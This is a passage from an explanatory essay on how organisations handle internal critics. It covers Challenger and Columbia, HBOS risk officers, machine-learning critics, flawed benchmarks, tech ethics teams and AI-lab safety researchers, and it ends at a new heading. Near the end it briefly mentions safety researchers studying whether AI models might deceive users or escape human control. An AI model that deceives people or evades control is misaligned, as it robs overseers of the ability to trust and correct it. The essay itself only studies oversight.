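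Other critics think the reforms address too small a problem. *Psychology needs to get tired of winning* (2022) argues that the new practices are necessary but that psychologists still pursue publishable results instead of working steadily on problems. Even if every finding replicated, the field could be left with reliable facts that do not form a coherent body of knowledge. The article argues that psychologists are unlikely to stop chasing publications, so it recommends reforms like registered reports, which let them continue but make it harder to publish with bad methods.

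## Safety engineers and bank risk officers

A psychologist who thinks her field's samples are too small can at least use larger ones in her own studies, whereas if an engineer thinks a rocket is unsafe, a superior can overrule her and launch it. However, an organisation can act on criticism much faster than a field can, since one order may change what everyone does the next morning.

### The night before Challenger

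Morton Thiokol made the space shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters in Utah. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between each booster's segments, with a second ring as a backup in case the first leaked. Since 1982, NASA had classed the seal as a part whose failure could destroy the shuttle. After the Challenger disaster, the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986) questioned the people who had argued about the seals on 27 January 1986, the evening before the launch.

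That afternoon Robert Ebeling, a manager at Thiokol, heard that the night would be very cold and called the engineers together. Forecasters expected 26°F (−3°C) at launch time. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site in Florida, asked for charts and insisted that engineers, rather than programme managers, decide what temperature to recommend. After a first conference call at 5:45 pm, one NASA manager thought Thiokol was recommending a delay, while his boss thought it was only raising questions.

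The main call began at 8:45 pm and linked Thiokol's staff in Utah with the launch site and with the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which managed the boosters for NASA. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, argued that cold would harden the O-rings and make them seal more slowly. He compared using a hardened ring to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. His best evidence came from the coldest launch so far, in January 1985, when the O-rings had been at 53°F (12°C). Hot gas had got past the first ring on both boosters and turned the grease behind it jet black. But someone pointed out that gas had also got past a seal on a flight launched at 75°F. When NASA staff asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't, and that he had been trying to get better data since October. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, then recommended not launching below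 53°F.

Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, rejected the reasoning. He thought the second ring would hold if the first failed. He also objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights, and that the rule might stop NASA from launching until April. George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice.

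Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about thirty. Boisjoly showed his photographs again, and his colleague Arnold Thompson sketched the joint on a pad. Both stopped when they saw the managers were not persuaded. Jerald Mason, the senior executive present, said they had to make a management decision and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then decided among themselves. They had some supporting evidence, since tests had shown that an O-ring still sealed with an eighth of an inch cut out of it. At about 11 pm one of them read out a recommendation to launch. A NASA manager asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, and nobody spoke. Challenger broke apart the next morning, killing all seven people on board.

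Lund later told the commission that Thiokol had always had to show NASA that it was ready to fly. That night, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and he had not noticed the change. The engineers could not have met this standard. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out that some seals had survived, so nobody could have proved that they would all fail.

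An invented calculation shows how much the burden of proof matters. Suppose a delay costs $5 million and the loss of a shuttle and its crew counts as $5 billion. Waiting is then worthwhile if the cold adds more than one in a thousand to the chance of disaster. Boisjoly's evidence was too weak to prove that the joint would fail, but it could easily have justified fearing an added risk that large. Mulloy seems to have thought agreeing would cost much more because, as his remark about April suggests, he had in mind a permanent rule that could have grounded shuttles for much of the winter. In the first call, though, Thiokol had suggested waiting only until noon or the afternoon.

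Thiokol could probably have stopped the launch, since Hardy had said he would not overrule it. But the decision belonged to the company's managers, and the engineers could only advise them. The objection also did not reach the people at NASA who gave the final approval. Mulloy telephoned Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager, at about 11:30 pm to discuss the ships that would recover the boosters, but did not mention the O-rings. The launch director, who had not heard of the objection either, later testified that he would have stopped the launch if he had known, though hindsight may have influenced his answer.

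### Vaughan's explanation

The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed themselves, at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer. Many people concluded, more harshly, that managers under pressure to keep to the schedule had knowingly risked the crew's lives. The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this the "amoral calculator" explanation and argues that it is wrong in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998). The article summarises her book of two years earlier, for which she worked through NASA's records back to 1977.

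In Vaughan's account, the dangerous decision came gradually. After some launches, engineers found damaged seals in boosters recovered from the sea. Each time, the engineers and managers responsible treated the damage as a heightened risk, analysed it, found what looked like a local cause and declared the risk acceptable. They then judged the next incident against the new standard. Most flights showed no damage, which made each incident look isolated. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance. People who would once have taken a fault as a warning come to regard it as normal, without deciding to ignore a danger.

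Schedule pressure still matters in this explanation, but it affected the engineers too. Thiokol's engineers rushed to finish before midnight, when expensive launch preparations would begin, and faxed their charts without going over them together. NASA's managers found errors in them. The engineers also had the data to compare temperature with seal damage across all the launches, but had never done so. After the accident, two of the commission's investigators made that comparison and found a clear relationship.

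That makes the critics partly responsible. They were asking an organisation that trusted numbers to act on a judgement, and they had not produced the most persuasive numbers available. But they had only a few hours, and Vaughan herself thinks the experts' observations and intuition should have been enough to stop a launch in such unusual conditions. NASA's demand for rigorous proof made much more sense when engineers were arguing that a launch was safe than when they were arguing for caution.

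She also explains the silence at the end of the call. NASA staff could not hear the private discussion and did not know that Thiokol's engineers still objected. The engineers did not know that people at the other sites had expected the launch to be called off. All but one of the engineers expected further damage to the boosters rather than a catastrophe, and the one who feared the worst followed the usual etiquette about who could speak. A manager might have learned more by asking each engineer by name for an opinion than by asking whether anybody disagreed.

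The sociologist Diane Vaughan and the Rogers Commission, which investigated the Challenger accident, disagree most directly about whether managers broke the rules. The commission criticised NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center for trying to resolve serious problems internally. Before each of six consecutive flights, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, had formally waived a restriction on launching with the suspect seals, and top officials did not know about the waivers. Vaughan found that such actions followed NASA's written procedures.

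Aldrich's testimony mostly supports Vaughan. He said that managers had to pass critical problems up to him, but that Marshall's managers apparently had not considered the seal problem serious enough. They had also stopped classing seal damage as an anomaly, so it never appeared in the reports that would have alerted him. The rules worked only for problems that somebody had already recognised. However, Aldrich thought reviews of the seals in the summer of 1985 had bypassed his office in breach of the documented reporting channels, so Vaughan's claim that nobody broke any rules may be too strong.

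The disagreement matters for reform. If the managers were reckless, NASA could replace or punish them. If Vaughan is right, their successors would inherit the same standards and probably make similar decisions, so a critic would need to appeal to someone outside the group that set those standards.

### Columbia and the technical authority

On 16 January 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank and hit its left wing 82 seconds after liftoff. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board counted three requests for pictures of the wing in orbit and at least eight other missed chances to discover the damage. The first request came from the head of the group that reviewed film of the launch, because none of the cameras had captured the impact clearly. Two days later Rodney Rocha, NASA's chief engineer for the shuttle's heat protection, asked by email whether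 the crew would inspect the wing, but nobody answered him.

The engineers needed pictures because their calculations could not reliably show how badly the debris had damaged the shuttle. Analysts had tested their software on debris of up to 3 cubic inches, and this piece was about 1,200. The program predicted a hole deeper than the protective tile, but the analysts discounted the result because the program usually overestimated the damage from small pieces. Managers nevertheless declined to request the images. In CAIB's words, NASA "inverted this burden of proof", since the engineers had to show that the shuttle was in danger without the pictures that might have shown it. Lund had described the same reversal seventeen years earlier.

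The engineers also had little access to the mission's managers. NASA's rules required these managers to meet every day, but they met five times in sixteen days. The managers gave three minutes to the engineers' analysis, which had taken forty minutes to present at a lower level. Their chair, Linda Ham, said at one meeting that there was not much anyone could do about the foam during the flight. Columbia broke up on its return, and all seven astronauts died. If Ham was right, pictures would not have saved them. Tim Furniss reported for FlightGlobal in 2003 that the board's chairman told Congress he did not know whether pictures would have changed the outcome.

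NASA had safety staff in these discussions, but CAIB found that they were largely silent. They depended on the shuttle programme for most of their funding and lacked the means to do their own detailed analyses. The commission that investigated Challenger had wanted a safety chief at headquarters to be responsible for carrying out safety work, but by 2003 that official handled policy, advice, coordination and budgets instead. In a clear case of decoupling, NASA had written the recommendation into its organisation chart without fully putting it into practice.

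The board therefore recommended an independent technical authority with power over specific decisions. Only this authority could allow exceptions to technical standards, and it would also decide what counted as an anomaly and verify for itself that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. In 1985 Mulloy was responsible for delivering the boosters and could also waive the restriction on launching them. Under the board's plan, he would have had to seek that waiver from someone who gained nothing from launching on time.

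The board had good reason to focus on exceptions. NASA had granted 3,233 of them for parts whose failure could destroy the shuttle, and had left more than a third of these unreviewed for ten years. NASA later created technical authorities for engineering, safety and crew health that could reach senior management without going through the projects they oversaw.

It is hard to tell from accidents alone how well this worked. The shuttle lost two crews in its first 113 flights and none in the next 22, but even at the earlier loss rate, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would have been about two in three. An authority made up of NASA engineers could also come to accept the same faults as everyone else, even if it were independent of the schedule, and it would still rely on the projects for much of its information.

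### Did Artemis II test how NASA hears dissent?

A more recent dispute was over the heat shield of Orion, the capsule for NASA's Artemis missions to the Moon. On its uncrewed test flight, Artemis I, charred pieces of the shield broke off during re-entry. The Planetary Society's *What's keeping the Artemis astronauts safe?* reports that NASA investigated for more than a year and called in an independent review team once its engineers were confident of their explanation. NASA then planned to fly a crew on Artemis II with the same kind of shield but a different path through the atmosphere. Charles Camarda, a former astronaut and heat-shield expert, objected that NASA had not tested the new path without a crew, according to Scientific American.

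In January 2026 Jared Isaacman, NASA's new administrator, invited Camarda and another former astronaut, Danny Olivas, to meet the engineers who had investigated Orion's heat shield. Ars Technica's *Is Orion's heat shield really safe?* says that the chair of the independent review also took part and that Isaacman let two journalists sit in. But Behind the Black's *Isaacman okays flying Artemis 2 manned despite heat shield questions* says that Isaacman began by saying he had accepted the decision to fly. *Artemis II Heatshield Concerns*, a first-person account apparently by Camarda, complains that he would not be allowed to present his own case.

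Few disputes of this kind take place in front of reporters, so the meeting is useful evidence about critics' access. They could hear from the engineers directly, and some people found the explanations reassuring. Olivas, who had taken part in NASA's review of the shield, told KQ2 he believed NASA had "done the job". The blogger at Behind the Black had opposed flying a crew but felt somewhat less worried after reading the report.

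Camarda's case is a much weaker test of whether dissent can change a decision, because Isaacman had already decided. Camarda was also a former employee by then, so his treatment does not show what happened to any serving engineer who disagreed. These accounts also do not show whether a technical authority objected. NASA may have been right to reject Camarda's argument. A safe flight would not prove that it had handled the dispute well, since several shuttle flights before 1986 ended safely despite damage to their booster seals during launch.

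### Paul Moore and the risk officers

A bank's risk officer also has to object to activities that earn colleagues money. The damage from bad lending usually takes years to appear, so there is rarely a single moment when a warning could have prevented it.

Paul Moore was head of group regulatory risk at HBOS, a large British bank, in the early 2000s. In written evidence to a parliamentary committee in February 2009, he said he had told the board to slow down and had warned that the bank's sales culture was out of balance with its controls. The chief executive, James Crosby, dismissed him, and a sales manager with no background in risk replaced him. In 2008 HBOS nearly collapsed, and its rival Lloyds TSB and the taxpayer rescued it.

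Crosby said Moore's allegations had no merit. HBOS had hired KPMG, which was also its auditor, to investigate them, and KPMG had found against Moore. In 2013 the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards published its own inquiry, *An accident waiting to happen*, which traced the bank's failure mainly to losses on corporate and international lending and on treasury investments. Moore had not predicted those losses, and much of his work had concerned sales to ordinary customers. But the inquiry also found that risk managers at HBOS had low status compared with the lending divisions, which supports his broader complaint.

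In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli examined whether large American bank holding companies are safer when their risk officers are powerful. They scored each bank on whether it had a chief risk officer, whether that person was a senior executive and among the five best-paid, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. They also scored whether the board's risk committee had an independent director with banking experience and how often it met. They combined these scores into an index that measures the risk officer's standing but does not count how many objections anyone raised or won.

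Banks with higher scores before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans, better profits and better share returns during it. They also had lower tail risk, a measure of how much a bank's shares lose on their worst days. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year was associated with lower tail risk and higher returns on assets in the next.

This fits the idea that powerful risk officers restrain dangerous lending, but a cautious board may both pay its risk officer well and avoid risky mortgages. In that case, the bank would have done almost as well with a weaker officer. Comparing each bank with itself over time removes lasting differences in culture, but not the effect of a new chief executive who promotes the risk officer and cuts risky lending in the same year. The comparison could also understate the officer's effect, because a bank that plans to take large risks has more reason to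 hire a strong risk officer. A better test would track banks that a regulator had forced to strengthen the post and compare them with similar banks it had left alone.

### Access, answers and the power to stop

People often describe a critic like Boisjoly or Moore as having "a voice", but organisations give their critics quite different powers.

| Power | What decision-makers have to do | How it can fail |
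|---|---|---|
| Access | Hear the objection | They listen and carry on |
| Required written answer | Give reasons that others can check later | The reply is late or evasive |
| Blocking power | Wait until the critic agrees or someone with authority overrules him | The critic gives way, or blocks too much |

Boisjoly had access to Thiokol's executives and NASA's booster managers, and by his own account Moore had access to his board, but neither could make anyone act. A rule requiring a written answer to the engineers' objection would have helped Boisjoly somewhat. Thiokol did send NASA a written case for launching, but nobody had to explain in writing why the engineers' original recommendation was wrong. If NASA had required that explanation and sent it to Aldrich with the recommendation, he would at least have known about the dispute. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's dissent process goes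 further by having a panel examine the objection.

The power to block a decision is stronger than the right to object to it, but its effect depends on who holds it. Thiokol's managers could probably have stopped the Challenger launch, but they gave way to NASA, a customer they wanted to keep. NASA's technical authority was meant to give this power to people who had no customer to keep. An AI company faces the same problem when it decides who can stop a release.

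Blocking a decision is also more disruptive than listening to an objection. Suppose an engineer has serious doubts about 10 launches out of 100, and one of the 10 would end in disaster. If she can stop all 10, she saves one crew but causes nine unnecessary delays. For a shuttle, that is well worth it. It may not be for a bank if the nine are profitable loans and the tenth would lose only a little money, so a bank may do better to let its risk officer block very large exposures and demand written answers about the rest. Even at NASA, the engineer's managers would see the nine delays but not the disaster she prevented, and they might take away her veto before she needed it.

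## Machine-learning critics and company ethics staff

Few critics of AI have had a veto. Some have been researchers whose standing let them criticise their own field, and technology companies have employed others to find ethical problems in products. Colleagues often agreed with these critics but tended to change how they worked only when the change suited their existing goals.

### Philip Agre and the demand for a better program

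Philip Agre earned his doctorate at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory in 1988, spent several years trying to reform AI, and then became a social scientist. Agre (1997) describes the freedom he had as a student. A foundation that supported military research paid for his first five years, and knowingly gave fellowships to several students who opposed militarism. While he was being paid to do AI, he read a lot of literary theory and phenomenology, the philosophical study of experience. MIT let students it considered smart follow odd ideas, even when their dissertation committees worried.

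Agre disputed most AI researchers' assumption that people act by working out a plan, a sort of program in the mind, and then carrying it out. He filled notebooks with detailed accounts of washing the dishes and taking out the rubbish, and came to think that people mostly improvise in surroundings they know well. He tried to explain this to his colleagues through the philosophy of Martin Heidegger, which annoyed them. They told him that everyone would believe him if he used his idea to write programs that solved problems better than anyone else's.

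Agre thought this was wrong, although it sounds fair and natural experiments won over economists in roughly this way. If every paper has to present a new working system, a researcher can't publish a sound criticism without building one. AI researchers also made claims about human knowledge and learning, but when those claims were challenged, they defended their work as engineering, in which only performance counts. And they used "planning" so loosely that it could describe almost any program, so anyone who built a program that didn't plan would be told that it did and that it wasn't new.

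Agre's own attempt at an alternative was Pengi, a program that played a video game by deciding afresh at each moment what to do. His fellow student David Chapman wrote it with some help from him. Pengi still viewed its world from above, as conventional programs did, and had no body and so no real location in the game. Agre concluded that it was not the clear alternative they had hoped for. A working system needs several methods at once, and each conventional method a dissident borrows moves the design back towards the old assumptions. He conceded that colleagues who called such programs incremental were partly right.

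By 1997 the Pengi paper was widely cited, and work in its style was an established approach within AI. Some researchers had therefore changed their practice, but Agre doubted that he was the reason. The American military had become interested in autonomous battlefield robots, which have to react to changing surroundings, and other researchers were working on similar problems. He could not tell whether he had influenced the field or had happened to work on what its funders were about to want. He had also hoped that AI researchers would learn to examine their own assumptions as part of their technical work. *Making AI Philosophical Again* (Masis, 2025) reconstructs that proposal as part of Agre's intellectual legacy, but Agre saw no organised critical school emerge in AI.

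He eventually gave up on revolution. He advised critics to predict what practical problems a mistaken assumption would cause, and then look for them in the technical work. Colleagues can check such a prediction without reading Heidegger.

### Rahimi, LeCun and alchemy

Ali Rahimi, who worked at Google, had a much better platform. In December 2017 NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, gave him and Ben Recht its Test of Time award for a paper they had written ten years earlier. Rahimi used the prize talk to say that "machine learning has become alchemy", as Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi* (2017) reported, meaning that researchers had methods that worked but did not know why.

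One of his examples was batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a neural network during training. It works very well, and its inventors had offered a speculative explanation of why. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), another critique from inside the field, traces how later researchers repeated this speculation as fact, in one case calling it "well-known". One of its authors admitted that he had similarly claimed, without running an experiment, that having many irrelevant variables gives an attacker more room to fool a model.

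Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, replied within days. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he called the comparison insulting and wrong. He argued that inventions usually come before the theory that explains them, as the telescope came before optics and the steam engine before thermodynamics. He also thought the complaint was dangerous, because researchers had once abandoned working neural networks for more than ten years in favor of methods that came with proofs, when nobody could prove that training the networks would succeed. LeCun told Rahimi to fix the field's understanding of its methods if he was unhappy with it, which is much what Agre's colleagues at MIT had said to him.

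LeCun had worked on neural networks through those years, so he was not neutral, but their later success supports his view that demanding more rigour can hold a field back. His list of inventions is weaker evidence because it includes only those that worked.

He had also answered a demand that Rahimi and Recht said they were not making. In *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), they explained that by rigour they meant better experiments more than better theorems, and that they did not want anyone to invent less. They wanted researchers to run simple controlled experiments, as physicists do. Rahimi later recommended removing the parts of a system one at a time to see what each contributes. Both men accepted some blame for the confusion, because a joke about the "rigor police" had backfired and Rahimi had panicked on stage and left out a sentence praising batch normalisation.

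The critics also corrected one of their examples of unstable training, which turned out to be an ordinary software bug. Adam, a popular training method, divides by 1 − β₂ᵗ at step t, with β₂ normally set to 0.999. A change in rounding had turned β₂ into 1, so the program was dividing by zero. This was a healthy exchange by Helen Longino's standard, since both sides gave reasons and the critics revised a claim. Synced also reported that Rahimi gave a softer answer about six hours after LeCun's post, and that LeCun partly agreed.

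Rahimi and Recht also argued, with less attention, that researchers adjust the design of a neural network until the usual training methods work on it. A faster training method may then produce a network that does worse on new data, because everyone has chosen designs that suit the old method. This is a kind of sunk investment, but because it lies in designs that the whole field shares, even a newcomer who has never learned the old method inherits it.

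The word "alchemy" stayed in use. Kolter (2024) offered "a lukewarm defense of alchemy" in *Is this really science?*, a keynote at a workshop on scientific methods for understanding neural networks. Recht has since defended much of how the field works, and thinks it has thrived on open data, code that anyone can rerun, and competitive testing.

### Benchmarks

The competition takes place on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems for comparing models. According to *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, climbing benchmark rankings has been the main way machine learning advances, so anyone who thinks the progress is real has to accept that benchmarks have in some sense worked. But a benchmark can work as a contest without measuring what its name suggests.

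*Measuring What Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 16 per cent of the benchmarks used statistical tests to compare models. Suppose one model answers 80 per cent of 200 questions correctly and another answers 83 per cent. If their errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 3.9 percentage points, so the gap could easily be luck. On MMLU, a widely used benchmark with 14,042 questions, the standard error would be under half a point and the same gap would almost certainly be real.

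Adding questions to a benchmark doesn't help if the answer key is wrong or the test measures the wrong thing. Edward Leamer made the same point with the example of measuring a coin with faulty rulers. Bean and colleagues found that about half the benchmarks they examined were meant to measure abstract qualities, such as reasoning or harmlessness, that their makers had not clearly defined.

An attendee's blog post, *neurips 2025*, describes a talk by a speaker named Mitchell at the same conference, since renamed NeurIPS. Mitchell urged researchers to doubt impressive results, replicate them and study failures. The blogger added that nobody replicates anything or reports standard errors. That is an exaggeration, but it resembles Rahimi and Recht's complaint from eight years earlier. Their criticism had often been acknowledged, but the basic experimental habits they wanted were still far from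 universal.

One reform came much faster. In 2026 OpenAI withdrew its support for two coding benchmarks after auditing them. One was SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI had helped produce in 2024. It consists of 500 problems from real software projects, and automatic tests decide whether a model has solved each one. The Decoder reported that OpenAI examined the 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 per cent, about 82, had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. Some of the problems had also appeared in leading models' training data. On 23 February OpenAI announced that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. In September Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, rated it "Flawed".

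OpenAI could act quickly because the critics belonged to the organisation that decided which scores it would publish, so they did not have to convince referees or a rival's managers. Any programmer could also see the fault by looking at a test and noticing that it rejected a correct answer. OpenAI lost little by dropping the benchmark, since its engineers' skills were just as useful on other problems and its models had little room left to improve on the old ones. If the 82 flawed tests rejected every correct solution, a perfect programmer would score about 84 per cent, and the best models already scored about 80.

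The change was also small. OpenAI replaced a worn-out test but kept comparing models by their scores, and a new public benchmark can leak into training data just as the old one did. The audits changed practice quickly partly because acting on them did not require OpenAI to stop comparing models by score.

### Company ethics staff

Ethics staff at technology companies usually wanted changes that would burden someone else. By the early 2020s, many large companies had published principles for ethical AI and hired people to apply them. Outsiders often dismissed this as "ethics washing", a show of concern put on for the public. Two teams of researchers asked the staff what happened when they tried to change a product.

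*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) is based on interviews with 25 people, mostly current or former ethics workers at technology companies. Four worked in machine learning without an ethics role. The researchers had approached more than 150 people, many of whom declined because of non-disclosure agreements or legal advice. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) is based on interviews with 26 American professionals at eight companies between February and July 2023. Half worked for social media companies and half for companies that sell mainly to other businesses. Most of these people dealt with problems such as biased or toxic output, unlike the safety teams at frontier AI labs that study catastrophic risks.

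Few ethics staff met open hostility. Product teams said they would be happy to help, then found there was no time before the launch. Ali and colleagues treat this as decoupling, and cite a survey in which 80 per cent of algorithm auditors had made recommendations that nobody carried out.

Product managers controlled the engineers, the budget and the schedule, and their careers depended on launching on time and raising figures such as revenue or monthly users. An ethics worker who wanted a better dataset might have to ask a manager to fund it from the project's budget. Teams also tended to consult ethics staff after they had trained a model, when the thorough remedies were most expensive. One scientist, brought in three months before an important launch, was told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think," even though the company had well-defined ethical guidelines and release procedures.

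Ethics staff also faced the burden of proof that the engineers at Morton Thiokol had failed to meet. An intern whom Ali and colleagues call James worked for a company that made its money by keeping users engaged. His team had to show that the company would lose more money by leaving its product unchanged than by restricting it. The company's data systems were poorly suited to finding such evidence, and he never saw anyone produce it. He also had three bosses in three months. Frequent reorganisations broke up the working relationships that ethics staff relied on.

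Company ethics staff did better at measuring problems than at fixing them. A company can add a fairness score to its testing software without any team giving anything up, but removing a feature causes conflict. One person interviewed by Ahlawat and colleagues had got such a score added, but said that "having people take action on it is another" matter. Several interviewees thought this was the right division of labour, because product managers also have to consider whether a model is useful and affordable. They have a point, since someone unaffected by delays may ask for too many. But this arrangement lets a company know how unfair its product is without requiring anyone to fix it.

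### How ethics staff got their way

The ethics staff had no authority, so they relied on persuasion. One, whom Ali and colleagues call Kate, rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" to engineers and instead told them she was there to help them make a better product. Another, Dave, found out who had the most influence on a team and made sure they were in the room when he presented his results.

These tactics worked best on people who were already sympathetic. Ethics staff sometimes gave up on indifferent teams, which may well have had worse problems. One director told Ali and colleagues that he had never needed to consult his company's fairness team, although academics had repeatedly criticised the company for racial bias in its algorithms. The researchers also contacted ten product managers at large technology companies, and only one of the six who replied had heard of a responsible AI team at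 their company. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that ethics staff may have been even more isolated than they realised.

Legal risk was the most effective argument. Several of the people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed had persuaded product teams by pointing to lawsuits or coming legislation, and one said that a single lawyer could overrule any number of unhappy executives. Describing an ethical problem as a product fault also worked, because a chatbot that makes things up or insults customers is hard to sell. During a public scandal or an election, managers let ethics staff make changes they would normally have resisted. Some of these changes lasted, and one engineer's emergency measure for handling sensitive content grew into a broader project.

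By relying on these arguments, which a company would accept, staff gradually let the company choose which problems they worked on, and many were left out. A product manager who worked on fairness said there was "virtually no way" to get work done on a problem if it carried no legal risk in the near future and fixing it would hurt the product. Fixing problems that affected small groups of users was also hard to justify, since it would barely change the company's main figures. Some staff complained that legal compliance had taken over their teams and crowded out work on explaining to users how a system reached its decisions.

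Formal reviews had more effect. At some companies, product teams had to document the risks of a new product and pass an ethics review before release, alongside the existing privacy and security reviews. Some of these ethics reviews began as voluntary, with ethics staff asking one team after another to take part, and became compulsory once senior leaders supported them. Reviewers could then insist on essential changes before launch and schedule the rest for later. This reaches the third step of effect, because people routinely worked differently. It is unknown whether the products did less harm, and ethics staff found it hard to show what harm they had prevented.

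Even a compulsory review didn't settle who had the final say. One ethics team wanted a new generative AI product to refuse certain sensitive requests. The product team regarded the ability to answer them as a selling point and kept it, but accepted more cautious recommendations for other parts of the system.

Nearly all this evidence comes from the critics, who may underestimate how often a product manager had a good reason to refuse. The interviews also reflect when they took place. Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed people during a wave of layoffs, when companies were hurrying to add generative AI to their products. Some participants lost their jobs before or after taking part, and one was informally continuing a laid-off colleague's work as a volunteer. Ethics staff may have had more authority before 2023, or gained some since.

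### Why the risk falls on the individual

When a company doesn't require a safety review, a reviewer who delays a launch seems to be acting on her own choice rather than company policy, so an annoyed manager can blame her. She also needs that manager's goodwill for the next product, and she has little other influence. She therefore falls sooner than a reviewer with a formal mandate into the "effectiveness" trap that James Thomson saw in the State Department, where people keep quiet now to preserve their influence for later.

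Dave, who had started his company's AI ethics work, left because of the pressure. He expected that if a serious problem appeared around a launch, he would be the one to find it and would have to blow the whistle without protection. He thought the people companies asked to tell teams to cancel their products were often too junior to make such decisions. Other interviewees said the pressure was worse for people from groups that suffer discrimination, who often cared most about the work and felt most obliged to speak up.

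Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist, helped lead Google's ethical AI team until December 2020. She and several co-authors had written a paper on the risks of large language models, including bias and the environmental cost of training them. Google told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. She replied with conditions, such as learning who had reviewed the paper, and said she would arrange a date to leave if Google refused them. She also emailed colleagues, criticising the company's record on diversity.

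Google maintained that Gebru had resigned. Jeff Dean, its head of AI, told staff that the authors had submitted the paper a day before its deadline, although the company required two weeks for review, and that the paper ignored relevant research. He said Gebru had set conditions for staying, Google had not met them, and it had accepted her decision to leave. Gebru maintained that Google had fired her, saying she had not yet resigned and had proposed to discuss a leaving date after her holiday. Google instead ended her employment immediately, citing her email to colleagues. Some of those colleagues also disputed Dean's explanation, saying that Google often approved papers at equally short notice.

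The two sides largely agree about the sequence of events. Gebru offered to leave, and Google removed her sooner than she had offered, so neither "fired" nor "resigned" fully describes what happened. A threat of exit, in Hirschman's sense, works only on an employer that would rather keep the critic. Gebru's post licensed her to criticise AI, but this paper criticised a technology that Google was already using in its search engine. Most of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed lacked her international reputation, so they had reason to expect even less protection.

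## Safety researchers in AI labs: what they may say and what it costs them

Google fell out with Timnit Gebru over a paper on the risks of a technology the company was already using. Frontier AI labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, employ full-time safety researchers to look for such risks, including whether a model might deceive its users, help someone build a weapon or escape human control. Even a researcher's warning that the product might one day kill people may repeat what the chief executive has already said in public.

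A safety researcher in an AI lab depends on her employer more than most critics do. An economist who doubts a colleague's model can usually get the data and build another. A safety researcher needs the lab's unreleased models, training records and computers, and the lab decides how much access she gets. Even without forbidding a study, the lab can prevent it by giving her too little computing power until the model is on sale.

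A safety researcher is paid partly in shares. If she holds $2 million of them and her warning takes 5 per cent off the company's value, she loses $100,000. Few warnings would do that much damage. The greater danger is usually that she loses the shares altogether, either by leaving before they vest (become hers) or because her contract lets the company withhold them. The sums have grown quickly. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that Anthropic was preparing to list on the stock market at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. Wealth can also make a critic freer, since a researcher who has already sold a few million dollars' worth of shares can afford to resign.

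### The 2024 departures from OpenAI

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. It originally promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by that date. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* says the company promised 20 per cent of its total computing power, which is a broader commitment. If OpenAI then quadrupled its computing power, the original allocation would be only 5 per cent of the total.

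Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team with chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024. He said that his team had been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He had disagreed with the company's leaders about priorities for quite some time, so they had evidently let him argue. OpenAI closed the team that week and moved its work into other research groups.

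Transformer counted eight people known for their concerns about AI safety who had recently left OpenAI. The company had reportedly dismissed two of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for leaking. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* noted that nobody outside the company knew what they had allegedly leaked. Aschenbrenner later said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

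Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left OpenAI because he no longer trusted it to behave responsibly. The company wanted him to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage it. He refused, which put nearly $2 million in vested shares at risk. OpenAI backed down after the press covered the story, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

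A promise not to criticize a company goes well beyond confidentiality, which covers secrets. Kokotajlo could have broken it by calling the company careless, even if he disclosed nothing. It would also have weakened exit, Albert Hirschman's term for leaving an organization, because a resignation puts little pressure on a company if the person leaving can't explain why.

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". Ordinary whistleblower law didn't help them much either, because it protects people who report lawbreaking and many of the risks they feared weren't yet illegal. They asked the companies to drop agreements that barred staff from speaking about risks, and to give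 staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.

The signatories accepted that staff should protect trade secrets when criticising their employer. This left open who would decide whether a particular conversation had revealed one. Two years later, OpenAI and three of its researchers quarrelled over much the same question.

### Leaving in protest, and agreeing without leaving

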